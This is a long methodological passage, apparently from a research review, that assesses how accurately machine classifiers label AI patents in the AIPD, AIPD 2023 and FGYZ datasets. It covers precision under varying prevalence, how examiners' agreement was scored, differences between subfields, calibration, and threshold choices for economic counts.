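Seeds made up one fifth of the FGYZ test cases, a much higher share than any subfield has among real patents. As an earlier section explained, precision falls when AI is rarer, even if the classifier makes errors at the same rates. The formula is:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The false positive rate is the share of true non-AI cases that the classifier labels as AI. In the FGYZ test it was 14 / 1,973, or 0.71%.

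Suppose a collection has 100,000 patents, of which 2,000 belong to a subfield. With a recall of 91.3%, the classifier finds about 1,825 of them. It also wrongly accepts 0.71% of the other 98,000, or about 695. Precision is then 1,825 / 2,520, or 72%. The same calculation gives these results at other levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | Precision at the FGYZ error rates |
|---:|---:|
| 20% (the test set) | 97% |
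| 10% | 93% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 1% | 57% |

The lower rows are realistic for several subfields. The original AIPD labelled 6.6% of US patent documents as planning and control, 1.3% as machine learning and 0.6% as speech. These percentages come from a classifier, so they suggest only the rough scale of the true prevalences.

The false positive rate is uncertain because it is based on only 14 false positives. Its Wilson interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.2%, which at 2% prevalence implies a precision between 61% and 81%.

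These figures assume that the classifier rejects ordinary non-AI patents as reliably as it rejects anti-seeds, which is unlikely because anti-seeds are the easy cases. If 5% of non-AI patents were close to the boundary and the classifier wrongly accepted one in ten of those, precision at 2% prevalence would drop from 72% to 61%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the direction of the change agrees with what Erana and Finlayson found on borderline patents.

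The any-AI rule adds another source of error. Fang and colleagues count a patent as AI if any of seven subfield models accepts it. If each model wrongly accepts 0.71% of non-AI patents and no two models wrongly accept the same patent, about 5% of non-AI patents will be counted as AI. With a true AI share of 10% and unchanged recall, precision would be about 67%. The models probably share some mistakes, so precision would be higher than this. Recall could be higher too, because a patent that belongs to several subfields could be accepted by any of several models.

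### How well people do

A classifier can't be expected to agree with the examiners more than the examiners agree with one another. Toole and colleagues therefore scored the examiners on the same 368 documents and reported a precision of 34.8% and a recall of 81.6%. Their method of calculating these figures understates the examiners' performance.

Two examiners read each document. They agreed that 31 documents contained AI and that 253 did not, and they disagreed on the other 84. A third examiner, the adjudicator, decided that 9 of the 84 contained AI and 75 did not.

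Toole and colleagues scored the examiners by comparing the examiners' judgements with the final labels. They counted each disagreement twice, once for the examiner the adjudicator supported and once for the examiner overruled, but counted each agreement only once, even though two examiners had made the same judgement. This gave 452 observations: 40 true positives, 75 false positives, 9 false negatives and 328 true negatives.

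Counting all 736 individual judgements seems fairer. Each of the 31 agreements on AI then counts as two true positives, making 62, and the adjudicated cases add 9, for a total of 71. There are still 75 false positives and 9 misses.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Examiners, as published | 35% | 82% | 0.49 | 81% |
| Examiners, counting every judgement | 49% | 89% | 0.63 | 89% |
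| Original AIPD classifier | 41% | 38% | 0.39 | 87% |

Toole and colleagues concluded that the classifier had higher precision and accuracy than the examiners. Counting every judgement puts the examiners ahead on both measures and more than doubles their lead on the F1 score. The revised figures are still somewhat biased towards the examiners, because when both examiners make the same mistake on a document, it counts as two correct judgements.

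The final labels also depended heavily on the adjudicator. On average, the examiners labeled about 20% of the documents as AI, but the final share was 11% because the adjudicator rejected most of the disputed ones. Depending on how strict the adjudicator was, the number of AI documents could have ranged from 31 to 115. Some of the classifier's 22 false positives may be among the 75 documents that one examiner labeled as AI but the adjudicator did not.

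A later review found even larger differences between readers. Pairolero and colleagues gave each of three reviewers 100 documents that the AIPD 2023 labels as AI and the original AIPD does not. One reviewer judged that 59% of the documents contained AI, another judged that only 20% did, and the overall figure was 39%. All three read random selections from the same pool, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points. Most of the difference must come from how the reviewers understood AI, so a classifier's measured precision could differ by a factor of three depending on who reads the documents.

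This review also gives a rough upper limit on the precision of the AIPD 2023. Among documents published through 2020, the AIPD 2023 labels about 2.3 million as AI. The original AIPD also labels 1.18 million of these as AI, but not the other 1.11 million. If the AI label is correct for all of the first group and 39% of the second, precision is 70%.

That is generous, because the shared documents also include errors. The original AIPD labelled about 1.52 million documents as AI, and at a precision of 40.5%, about 610,000 of those labels are correct. Even if the AIPD 2023 kept all of the correct ones, its precision would be roughly 45%. This estimate mixes the standards of two groups of readers. A separate review of 229 disagreements, mostly a different kind of sample, put the AIPD 2023's precision at 68%, which is also well below 97%.

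### Checking a classifier without new labels

Fang and colleagues looked for indirect signs that the FGYZ classifier's labels were better than the AIPD's, rather than having readers label a new sample of patents. For each subfield, they sorted US patents into four groups: those labeled AI by both classifiers, by the AIPD only, by FGYZ only, and by neither. They then measured how closely the two disputed groups resembled the patents that both classifiers labeled AI.

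One measure uses citations. For two groups of patents, A and B, Fang and colleagues calculate how strongly A tends to cite B:

R(A→B) = (A's citations to B / A's citations to all patents outside A) / (patents in B / all patents outside A)

Suppose B contains 10% of the patents outside A but receives 30% of A's citations to outside patents. R(A→B) is 0.30 / 0.10, or 3, so A cites B three times as often as it would if it cited at random. Dividing by the size of B matters because non-AI patents vastly outnumber AI patents and would otherwise dominate the counts. Fang and colleagues then average the two directions to get a single measure of connectivity:

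C(A,B) = (R(A→B) + R(B→A)) / 2

In every subfield, the patents that only FGYZ labels as AI had stronger citation links to the patents that both classifiers label as AI than the AIPD-only patents did. In most subfields, the FGYZ-only patents also had weaker links to the patents that neither classifier labels as AI.

The other measure compares vocabulary. Each word w first gets a weight based on how rare it is among the patents that both classifiers reject:

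weight(w) = ln(total words in the rejected patents / (occurrences of w in the rejected patents + 1))

Fang and colleagues multiply this weight by the word's share of all the words in group A to get P_A(w), and do the same for group B. The similarity of the two groups is the sum, over all words, of the products:

S(A,B) = Σ P_A(w) × P_B(w)

The patents that only FGYZ accepts were closer in vocabulary to the shared AI patents in every subfield except natural language processing.

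The weights are meant to stop general technical language from dominating the comparison, but they may not be strong enough. Suppose "processor" makes up 1% of the words in both AI groups and 0.5% of the words in the rejected patents. Its weight is ln(200), or 5.3, and it adds (0.01 × 5.3)², or about 0.0028, to the similarity. Suppose "neuron" makes up 0.1% of the words in both AI groups and only one in a million in the rejected patents. Its weight is higher, at 13.8, but it adds only (0.001 × 13.8)², or about 0.0002. With these invented frequencies, "processor" adds about 15 times as much to the similarity as "neuron". Two groups could therefore score as similar mainly because both are about computers.

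The citation check is the more informative of the two because the FGYZ classifier uses only a patent's text, not its citations. The check is still not fully independent, because the anti-seeds have no close citation links to the seeds, and a classifier trained on them may learn wording associated with citation distance. The AIPD 2023 classifier was also trained on anti-seeds, but its borderline and examiner-labelled documents together had about twice the influence of its seeds and anti-seeds.

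A more basic limit is that the benchmark consists of patents on which the two classifiers agree, which are likely to be the obvious cases. The apple grader patent from earlier sections uses the vocabulary of fruit sorting and would probably cite other sorting machines. If only the AIPD labelled it as AI, its words and citations would count against the AIPD, even though the label would be right. The two classifiers also learned from many of the same seeds, so they may share mistakes, which would then become part of the benchmark.

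The checks also favour a stricter classifier. If one classifier accepts more patents than the other, its additional patents will tend to be further from the core of AI, even when many of them are correctly labelled. Setting the thresholds so that both classifiers label the same number of patents would make the comparison fairer, but it would still provide only group averages, which can't be used to calculate precision or recall.

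Fang and colleagues also cite as a sign of quality that most of the FGYZ classifier's predicted scores on the test documents are close to 0 or 1, but such scores can still be wrong. Pairolero and colleagues looked at documents on which the original AIPD and the AIPD 2023 disagree about machine learning. In 42% of these cases, one classifier gave a score of at least 0.9 and the other gave 0.1 or less, so one of the two had given an extreme score to the wrong answer.

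### A test that would settle the comparison

A fair test would apply both classifiers to the same patents, labeled by the same people. It should use only granted patents, because Fang and colleagues did not classify applications. It should also leave out every document that either team used for training, along with the rest of its patent family.

A simple random sample would waste most of the readers' time on patents that both classifiers correctly reject. It would be more efficient to sample separately from the four groups that Fang and colleagues defined, and then weight the results by the size of each group. The following numbers are invented, but show how the calculation would work for every million patents:

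| Group | Patents | Share that readers judge to be AI | Estimated AI patents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both classifiers say AI | 70,000 | 80% | 56,000 |
| Only the AIPD 2023 says AI | 80,000 | 40% | 32,000 |
| Only FGYZ says AI | 30,000 | 50% | 15,000 |
| Neither says AI | 820,000 | 1% | 8,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 111,200 |

The AIPD 2023 labels 150,000 patents as AI, 88,000 of them correctly, so its precision is 59% and its recall is 88,000 / 111,200, or 79%. FGYZ labels 100,000, 71,000 of them correctly, for a precision of 71% and a recall of 64%. In this example, FGYZ would suit a study that needs clear cases, and the AIPD 2023 would suit one that needs to find as many AI patents as possible.

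The patents that both classifiers reject need the largest sample, because a small error in estimating their AI share has a large effect on estimated recall. If 3% of them were AI instead of 1%, the recall of the AIPD 2023 would fall from 79% to 69%, and that of FGYZ from 64% to 56%. However, which classifier has the higher recall depends only on the two disputed groups, since both classifiers find the AI patents that they both accept and miss those that they both reject.

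Readers could also review a larger share of the patents with middling scores, as long as the researchers record each patent's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. The patents that Erana and Finlayson collected cannot be used to estimate precision across all patents, because they include only the least certain cases.

Two people should read each patent independently, without seeing either classifier's result, and label each subfield separately. Every reader should get patents from all four groups. Otherwise, a strict reader assigned most of the FGYZ patents would make that classifier look worse. The researchers should then publish results under a strict standard, which counts a patent as AI only if both readers label it that way, and a generous one, which requires only one reader. If the same classifier ranks higher under both standards, the ranking is fairly reliable, though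 the exact precision remains uncertain.

A sample of 400 patents from each of the first three groups and 1,200 from the last would be enough to estimate the share of AI patents in each of the first three to within about five percentage points. If two people read each patent, the 4,800 readings would take about 210 hours at the pace of the students who worked with Erana and Finlayson. Labelling eight subfields would be slower, though, because those students answered a single yes-or-no question. Adding the predictions that Wu and colleagues published would show how their models compare with FGYZ.

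A much easier first step would be to run the FGYZ classifier on the 368 documents that Toole and colleagues used. Fang and colleagues report training it only on seeds and anti-seeds, so these documents should not be in its training data. The sample is small and the labels are disputable, but this would be the first comparison of FGYZ and the original AIPD on the same examiner-labelled documents.

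## How reliability differs between subfields

Pooled scores hide large differences between subfields. Fang and colleagues report that the FGYZ classifier's scores for Chinese patents were more tightly grouped, and the classifier more confident, in subfields that are older and clearer in scope, such as machine learning, vision and speech.

Labels for speech and vision patents are plausibly more reliable than labels for planning patents, because speech and vision patents have distinctive inputs and planning patents do not. But a classifier can assign a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers who count speech patents need correct labels, so they have reason to check both whether labels in these subfields are more reliable and whether the classifier's confidence is good evidence of that.

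### Five measures side by side

| Subfield | Seeds | AIPD 2023 validation F1 | FGYZ test F1 | AIPD versions disagree | AIPD 2023 F1 in manual review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural language processing | 1,182 | 0.929 | 0.969 | 69% | 0.739 |
| Machine learning | 1,045 | 0.865 | 0.978 | 70% | 0.791 |
| Speech | 828 | 0.845 | 0.988 | 69% | 0.800 |
| AI hardware | 2,885 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 73% | 0.333 |
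| Computer vision | 879 | 0.776 | 0.953 | 69% | 0.840 |
| Planning and control | 1,587 | 0.686 | 0.961 | 63% | 0.698 |
| Knowledge processing | 725 | 0.648 | 0.963 | 67% | 0.667 |
| Evolutionary computation | 101 | 0.225 | None (recall 0) | 95% | Not published |

The seed counts and validation scores come from Pairolero and colleagues, who averaged each score over five trial runs on held-back examples. The disagreement column gives the share of documents that only one version of the AIPD puts in the subfield, out of all documents that at least one version puts there.

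The FGYZ test can't rank most of the subfields because their results differ by only a few documents. The classifier made one error on 201 speech documents, three on 356 in machine learning, three on 206 in knowledge processing and six on 391 in planning. In computer vision, which Fang and colleagues call a well-defined field, it made five errors on 254 documents, and its F1 score was lower than in planning and knowledge processing.

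The validation scores need adjusting before they can be compared across subfields, because precision rises with the share of positive examples, which was 15% for AI hardware but only 5% for speech. If every subfield had 5% positives and the error rates stayed the same, the F1 scores would be about 0.92 for natural language processing, 0.86 for speech, 0.85 for machine learning and 0.79 for vision. Knowledge processing would score about 0.68, AI hardware 0.65, planning 0.56 and evolutionary computation 0.38. The adjustment moves AI hardware from the middle of the list into the weaker group. Even 0.65 may overstate AI hardware's reliability, since 98% of its positive examples are seeds, which are usually easy to classify, compared with 82% for planning.

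The disagreement column is also misleading, because two versions that label very different numbers of documents are bound to disagree often. The AIPD 2023 put about 358,000 documents in natural language processing and the original put 157,000 there, so they would have disagreed on 56% even if the new version had kept every old label. Each version labelled about 930,000 documents as planning, which helps explain why that subfield has the lowest disagreement. A fairer measure is the share of the shorter list that also appears on the longer one. This is 77% for natural language processing, 19% for evolutionary computation and between 55% and 63% for the other six subfields. By this measure, the versions disagree about as much on speech as on AI hardware.

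For the manual review, Pairolero and colleagues looked for disagreements between the two versions in a batch of 1,000 documents published in 2019. Three people labelled 229 of these disagreements, with one person judging each. They aimed for 30 per subfield, but machine learning had only 28 and speech 21. The published results cover seven subfields and 199 cases, so the other 30 were probably in evolutionary computation, which those results omit.

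F1 scores are an awkward summary of such a small review. The AIPD 2023 had labelled all 21 disputed speech documents as speech, for example, so its recall was 100% by default. Since exactly one version is right about each disputed label, it is simpler to count how often the AIPD 2023 was right:

| Subfield | Disputes in which the AIPD 2023 was right |
|---|---:|
| Computer vision | 22 of 30 (73%) |
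| Machine learning | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Speech | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Natural language processing | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Planning and control | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Knowledge processing | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| AI hardware | 10 of 30 (33%) |

Each percentage is based on 30 cases, so it could easily be off by 15 points or more. Only hardware clearly differs from the other subfields. The AIPD 2023 was right in a third of the disputed hardware cases, compared with 63% in the other six subfields combined. The review probably also overstates the AIPD 2023's accuracy, because most of the borderline documents added to its training set were from 2018, only a year before the documents reviewed.

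### Too few examples: evolutionary computation

Evolutionary computation has a clear definition, and the examiners who read 800 documents for the original AIPD disagreed about it only once. Yet the AIPD 2023 and FGYZ classifiers both do badly on it. In the trial runs, the AIPD 2023 found 27% of the held-back positive examples, and only 21% of the documents it labelled positive were correct. The FGYZ classifier labelled all 32 of its test documents "not evolutionary computation", so it missed all six positive examples but was 81% accurate.

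Both teams blame the shortage of examples, which is surely part of the explanation. But a classifier trained on few examples usually memorises them and fails on new documents, whereas the final AIPD 2023 model identified only 41% of the positive examples it was trained on. Those examples may have had too little in common, since they combined 101 seeds, 35 borderline documents labelled by students and two documents labelled by examiners. The network's design could also be a cause.

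The training schedule may have worsened the FGYZ classifier's results. With 128 training documents in batches of 32, each epoch has only four parameter updates. Training stops after three epochs without improvement, and a model that labels every document negative is already about 80% accurate. If accuracy decided when to stop, as one passage in the appendix suggests, training could have ended after about 16 updates, when the step size had only just reached its full value. Fang and colleagues report that scores for the negative test documents centred on about 0.45, which fits this explanation because it is close to the 0.5 expected from an untrained model.

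A shortage of examples can be fixed by labelling more patents. The best design Erana and Finlayson tested did reasonably well with 24 labelled patents, although half of those were positive examples and the task was to recognise AI in general. For evolutionary computation, a few hundred hand-labelled patents might be enough, and people should be able to label them quickly because the definition is clear.

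Until someone does this, a search by classification code is probably safer than either classifier. Fang and colleagues dropped evolutionary computation from their economic analysis. The AIPD 2023 still includes it and assigns it about 166,000 documents published through 2020, more than three times as many as the original AIPD did.

### Unclear boundaries and doubtful seeds: AI hardware

AI hardware has nearly 29 times as many seeds as evolutionary computation, but its results are also weak. The FGYZ classifier missed 25 of the 155 hardware seeds in its test, more than half of its 43 misses across all eight subfields. In the manual review, the reviewers agreed with five of the 18 hardware labels that the AIPD 2023 gave to disputed documents, compared with seven of 12 for the original AIPD.

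Many of the hardware seeds may not be AI hardware. Of the 7,645 different seeds in the original AIPD, 2,659 were for hardware, so the random sample of 216 seeds that examiners read should have contained about 75 hardware seeds. But among all 800 documents they read, both examiners found AI hardware in only 21 and disagreed on about 23. Even if all 44 of these were hardware seeds, both examiners must have found no AI hardware in about 31 of the 75, or 40%. In the other subfields, the number of documents that both examiners marked positive was roughly equal to or higher than the number of seeds expected in the sample.

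The pooled check of the seeds missed this problem because it accepted any kind of AI. A patent on AI software that runs on an ordinary processor would pass as a hardware seed, even though the hardware is not what makes it AI. The problem probably comes from the seed query, since Toole and colleagues note that the hardware query departed furthest from their rule that several classification systems must agree.

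More seeds from the same query would only make the classifier better at reproducing that query. Similarly, the FGYZ classifier's F1 score of 0.897 for hardware measures agreement with labels that examiners would often reject.

Better labels would help but probably wouldn't solve the problem, because borderline patents are hard to classify even with consistent labels. When Erana and Finlayson used their full balanced set of 1,580 examples, half of them borderline, their best design had an F1 score of 0.91 on the easy patents and 0.69 on the borderline ones.

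Two simple checks can show whether a classifier does poorly in a subfield because it has too few examples or because the subfield is vaguely defined. One is to train the classifier on a quarter, a half and then all of the examples. If its score on new documents is still rising when it uses all of them, more examples should help. The other is to have two people label the same patents separately. If they often disagree, the definition needs work before anyone collects more labels.

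### Planning and knowledge processing

Planning and knowledge processing fall between these two cases. They have enough seeds, but examiners often disagree about which documents belong. Two examiners both found knowledge processing in 60 of the 800 documents and disagreed on about 114, compared with 54 and about 37 for natural language processing.

The original planning classifier missed fairly clear cases, while the one for knowledge processing gave high scores to doubtful ones. Toole and colleagues compared the classifiers' scores with two examiners' judgements on documents outside each subfield's training set. Both examiners found planning in 41 of these documents, but the planning classifier scored about half of them close to 0. The examiners disagreed about whether 110 documents involved knowledge processing, and the classifier for that subfield scored about half of those close to 1.

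The knowledge processing and planning subfields also overlap heavily. In the original AIPD, 73% of knowledge processing patents also had the planning label. So many machine learning patents (85%) and evolutionary computation patents (93%) had the knowledge processing label that in practice it worked more like a general label for AI software.

The AIPD 2023 considerably changed the lists of documents for both knowledge processing and planning. The number of knowledge processing documents published through 2020 fell from about 863,000 to 617,000. The total for planning stayed at roughly 930,000, but nearly half the list changed, with only 507,000 documents appearing in both the earlier and 2023 versions.

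In the manual review of documents on which the two versions disagreed, the AIPD 2023 was right only slightly more often than the original for planning and knowledge processing. The reviewers found planning in 25 of the 30 disputed documents for that subfield and knowledge processing in 26 of 30, so the errors in both versions were mostly missed patents rather than wrongly included ones. But the definitions of both subfields are so broad that a stricter reviewer might have rejected many of these documents.

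The FGYZ classifier's F1 scores of 0.961 and 0.963 do not reflect any of this, because its test largely excludes the kind of doubtful patent on which the examiners disagreed. This matters most for planning, the largest subfield in the results of Fang and colleagues, with roughly 14% of patents.

### When a classifier is confident and wrong

The claim about well-defined subfields rests on a box plot of the scores that the FGYZ classifier gave to Chinese patents. For each subfield, Fang and colleagues drew one box for the patents the classifier accepted and another for those it rejected. The classifier accepts patents that score at least 0.5, so the two groups can't overlap. Even random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would produce separate boxes centred on 0.75 and 0.25.

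The boxes in the plot are not guaranteed to be close to 0 and 1, and how close they are varies between subfields. But their closeness shows only how extreme the scores are. Nobody had labelled the Chinese patents, so the plot does not show how many of the scores were right.

Fang and colleagues' box plot for US test patents is more informative because it groups the patents by their existing labels. Except in evolutionary computation, the seeds mostly score near 1 and the anti-seeds near 0. But each box covers only the middle half of its group, so it can easily leave out low scores such as those of the 16% of hardware seeds that the classifier rejected.

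A classifier can also give extreme scores and still be inaccurate. Toole and colleagues found that the original AIPD's scores clustered near 0 and 1 in every subfield except evolutionary computation, which they interpreted as high certainty in most of the models' predictions. But when examiners checked documents outside the training set, fewer than half of the AIPD's AI labels were correct.

The two AIPD versions provide a more direct test. Pairolero and colleagues counted how often the versions disagreed with near certainty, meaning that one gave a score of at least 0.9 and the other 0.1 or less:

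| Subfield | Share of disagreements in which both versions were nearly certain |
|---|---:|
| Speech | 48% |
| Machine learning | 42% |
| Natural language processing | 37% |
| Knowledge processing | 36% |
| Planning and control | 34% |
| Computer vision | 30% |
| Evolutionary computation | 23% |
| AI hardware | 20% |

The AIPD classifiers seem to give more confident scores for speech and machine learning than for hardware, much as Fang and colleagues found for theirs. But their scores are also confident in cases they get wrong. In speech, the two versions disagree with confident scores on about 59,000 documents, a third of all those that either version labels as speech. Both versions gave scores near 0.5 in at most about 1% of disagreements.

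Cleaning up a speech dataset by rereading only the patents with middling scores would therefore miss most of the disputed ones. Comparing two classifiers trained on different data would find more of the errors.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about nine in ten of the patents with a speech score of 0.9 are speech patents. Calibration applies to groups of patents, so a confident error on one patent does not prove that a classifier is badly calibrated. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 13 million documents a speech score of 0.01, about 130,000 of them should still be speech patents.

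Researchers can check calibration by drawing a curve for each subfield:

1. Sort the patents into bands by their predicted score for that subfield.
2. Draw a random sample from each band.
3. Have people label the sampled patents without seeing the scores.
4. For each band, plot the average score on the horizontal axis and the share that people accepted on the vertical axis.

A well-calibrated classifier produces points along the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high. The AIPD 2023 release includes the raw scores, so only the labels are missing. With 100 patents per band, each point would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

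The following numbers are invented, but show what a curve for speech might look like in a collection of a million patents:

| Speech score | Patents | Average score | Share that people judge to be speech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.1 | 970,000 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 8,000 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 6,000 | 0.72 | 45% |
| 0.9 or above | 16,000 | 0.98 | 75% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and frequency, weighted by the number of patents in each band:

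ECE = Σ (patents in band / all patents) × |average score − actual share|

The speech classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) is only about 0.01 because almost all the patents in the average are the 970,000 that obviously have nothing to do with speech. Among the 22,000 patents that the classifier labels as speech, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of speech patents is 0.24. For a rare subfield, researchers should therefore report the gap separately for the patents that the classifier accepts.

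The usual definition of confidence causes the same problem. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) defines it as the probability a model assigns to its predicted label. By that definition, a patent on a door hinge with a speech score of 0.01 counts as a "not speech" prediction with 99% confidence. Average confidence for the speech subfield can then be very high simply because most patents are clearly about something else.

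Calibration is harder to define where people disagree about the labels, as they do for AI hardware. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes datasets that give each item a single label from those that record how human labelers split. If half of all qualified readers would call a chip AI hardware, a score of 0.5 is reasonable and 0.99 is too high, whichever label an adjudicator picks.

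By this standard, the original AIPD's natural language processing classifier performed best. Its median score was close to the middle of the scale on the 29 documents outside its training set that the examiners disagreed about. The median on disputed documents was close to 0 for most other subfields and close to 1 for knowledge processing.

### Why neural networks can be overconfident

This is partly because of how the classifiers learn. The FGYZ classifier minimises cross-entropy, a measure of error that keeps falling after the classifier has the right answer, as long as the score becomes more extreme.

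Easy training examples make this worse. If a network already separates every seed from every anti-seed, it can reduce the loss further just by making its outputs larger. A gap of 3 between the outputs for "speech" and "not speech" gives a score of 0.95, and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. Borderline examples would counteract this, but the training set contains almost none. Stopping early and penalising large parameter values limit the effect but may not remove it.

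The share of positive examples in the training set also matters, and its effect differs between subfields. Fang and colleagues trained every subfield model on about 20% positive examples, but most subfields are much rarer among real patents. If real patents otherwise resembled the training examples, the following formula would correct the scores:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds in real patents / odds in training)

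The original AIPD labelled 6.6% of documents as planning and 0.6% as speech. With those shares, a score of 0.95 would mean an 84% chance that a patent belongs in planning, but only a 31% chance that it belongs in speech. A speech score of 0.999 would still mean about 96%. These percentages are calculated from odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A score of 0.95 has odds of 19, and a training share of 20% has odds of 0.25. Dividing the score's odds by the training odds, then multiplying by the odds of the subfield's labelled share, gives the adjusted odds that a patent belongs in the subfield.

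The same score can mean very different things in different subfields, and high scores in a small subfield like speech may be less reliable than they look.

A third cause is a change in the documents. In tests of a fine-tuned text classifier, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found a calibration error of 0.056 on ordinary text and 0.202 on the same text in capital letters. A simple correction, which replaces each score with the frequency observed in its band, reduced the error on the capitalised text only to 0.160 when fitted to the ordinary text, but to 0.091 when fitted to the capitalised text. A correction fitted to seeds and anti-seeds would probably carry over to ordinary patents just as imperfectly, so the labelled sample should come from the patents that a researcher wants to count.

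Correcting a classifier's confidence scores sometimes makes them less reliable. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, divides a network's outputs by a constant to make its scores less extreme. For example, if the outputs for two classes differ by 3, dividing them by 3 lowers the higher score from 0.95 to 0.73. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested temperature scaling on image classifiers and found that it raised calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of image corruption, although such corrections had helped on familiar and mildly corrupted images.

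The FGYZ classifier may be less prone to overconfidence because it is a fine-tuned pretrained model. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that image classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were substantially better calibrated on changed data than those trained from scratch, though the FGYZ classifier works on text. The fine-tuning method can also matter. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes one intended to preserve a model's uncertainty, and reports that a language model trained this way on one set of questions remained well calibrated on three others. Nobody appears to have published a calibration curve for the FGYZ classifier, so whether it is similarly well calibrated is unknown.

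Recalibrating a classifier with temperature scaling changes its scores but not their order, which matters for AI hardware. If the classifier ranks ordinary chips above AI chips, recalibration can make the scores better estimates of probability, but the ordinary chips will still rank higher.

### How far the claim holds

The labels seem more reliable in machine learning, vision and speech. When the manual review's cases are pooled, the AIPD 2023 has an F1 score of 0.81 in these three subfields and 0.59 in planning, knowledge processing and hardware. Leaving out hardware raises the second score only to 0.68. The adjusted validation scores are also higher for the same three subfields. Natural language processing belongs in the more reliable group too, although Fang and colleagues don't name it.

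However, this support comes from the AIPD, while the claim is about the FGYZ classifier. In the FGYZ classifier's own test, only hardware and evolutionary computation were clearly weak, and vision ranked below planning and knowledge processing. The classifier was trained on many of the same seeds as the AIPD, so its reliability probably follows a similar pattern, but showing this would require a sample of ordinary patents labelled separately for each subfield.

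For now, a researcher has better reasons to trust a speech label than a hardware label, because speech has a clearer definition and sounder seeds. The higher scores for speech add little support. The AIPD versions most often gave high-confidence scores in speech and machine learning, but their disagreements in those subfields were also the most likely to involve a high-confidence error.

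## Choosing a threshold and correcting counts and regressions for error

A classifier produces scores, but economists usually need a yearly total, a count for each firm or a variable in a regression. They normally get these by applying a threshold to the scores, and the choice of threshold affects how many errors the data contain and what kind. Some errors cancel out in a total but still distort a regression.

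### When a count comes out right

Pairolero and colleagues start from the number of documents that a classifier correctly labels as AI. This number equals both the true count times recall and the predicted count times precision. Therefore:

true count × recall = predicted count × precision

The predicted count is right when precision equals recall, whether both are 95% or both are 20%. In the 368-document test of the original AIPD, 15 documents were correctly labeled as AI, which is 37.5% of the 40 true AI documents (recall) and 40.5% of the 37 predicted ones (precision). Because these two rates are similar, the predicted total was close to the true total even though 22 of the 37 AI labels were wrong.

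Researchers can correct a count of AI patents by multiplying it by the classifier's precision and dividing by its recall. But this correction works only where AI patents are about as common as in the test set, because precision depends on prevalence.

Suppose AI grows from 10% to 20% of patents, and the classifier keeps the error rates from the test, finding 37.5% of AI patents and wrongly accepting 6.7% of the others. Out of 100,000 patents a year, it labels about 9,800 as AI at first and 12,900 later. The first count is almost right, but the second is 36% too low, so the number of AI patents appears to grow by 31% when it has actually doubled.

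A formula based on the two error rates handles this better:

true share = (labelled share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the later year, this gives (12.9% − 6.7%) / (37.5% − 6.7%), or about 20%. The formula still assumes constant error rates, which may not hold when patent language changes.

### The thresholds in the AIPD 2023

At the default threshold of 50%, the AIPD 2023 labels about one and a half times as many documents each year as the original AIPD. Pairolero and colleagues suspect this is too many, because recall was higher than precision in their trial runs and in their manual review. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so the two should be equal at some threshold above 50%.

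The AIPD 2023 team could not look directly for the threshold at which precision equals recall, because they had used the 368 test documents to train the new classifiers. The original AIPD had equal precision and recall on those documents at a threshold of 35%, so the team looked for the AIPD 2023 threshold that gives the same number of AI documents per year as the original does at 35%.

| AIPD 2023 threshold | Purpose |
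|---:|---|
| 50% | Default |
| 81% | Balanced count, matched to 2000–2014 |
| 86% | Midpoint between 81% and 90% |
| 90% | Balanced count, matched to 2017 and later |
| 93% | Same volume as the original AIPD at its own 50% threshold |

All the balanced thresholds are based on one test with only 40 AI documents. Using the same threshold for every year also assumes that it balances precision and recall in each year as it does in the test, which is unlikely if the share of AI patents has grown.

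The gap between the 81% and 90% thresholds shows that the two versions produce different growth rates. A researcher who uses 86% throughout will count fewer documents than the benchmark before 2015 and more after 2016, so AI will seem to grow faster. Switching from 81% to 90% partway through would remove the difference, but only by making the new data follow the old classifier's trend. A study of growth should probably use one threshold for all years and repeat the analysis at the others.

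Pairolero and colleagues stress that matching the volume does not mean selecting the same documents. An economist who updates an older study at the 93% threshold will get similar totals but may credit different firms with the patents. Raising the threshold from 50% to 93% removes roughly a third of the AI labels, but it cannot remove a false positive that scores 0.99 or recover an AI patent that scores 0.05.

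The best threshold also depends on the research question. Pairolero and colleagues suggest that a study of how far AI has spread might favour recall, while researchers who want precision could raise the threshold instead of switching to a keyword search. They know of very little research on how the choice of threshold affects economic results. Anyone can test several thresholds using the dataset's raw scores.

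### Eight chances to be wrong

These thresholds are for the any-AI rule, which flags a patent if at least one of the eight subfield classifiers accepts it. If each classifier wrongly accepts 1% of non-AI patents and their errors are independent, the rule wrongly flags 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, of non-AI patents. In a set of 100,000 patents with 10,000 true AI patents, that is about 6,950 false positives, compared with 900 for a single classifier.

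The combined rate would be only 1% if all eight classifiers made the same mistakes, and 8% if no two ever did.

The rule also improves recall for patents that belong to several subfields. Fang and colleagues assigned 46% of US AI patents and 49% of Chinese AI patents to two or more subfields.

A stricter rule would count a patent as AI only if it is flagged in at least two subfields. If eight subfield classifiers each had an independent 1% false-positive rate, this rule would cut the share of non-AI patents wrongly flagged from 7.7% to about 0.3%. But it would also discard more than half of the patents that the FGYZ classifier labels as AI in each country, including inventions that truly belong to only one subfield. The rule is more useful for checking a result than as the main definition of an AI patent. A milder improvement is to leave out a classifier known to be weak, as Fang and colleagues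 did with evolutionary computation.

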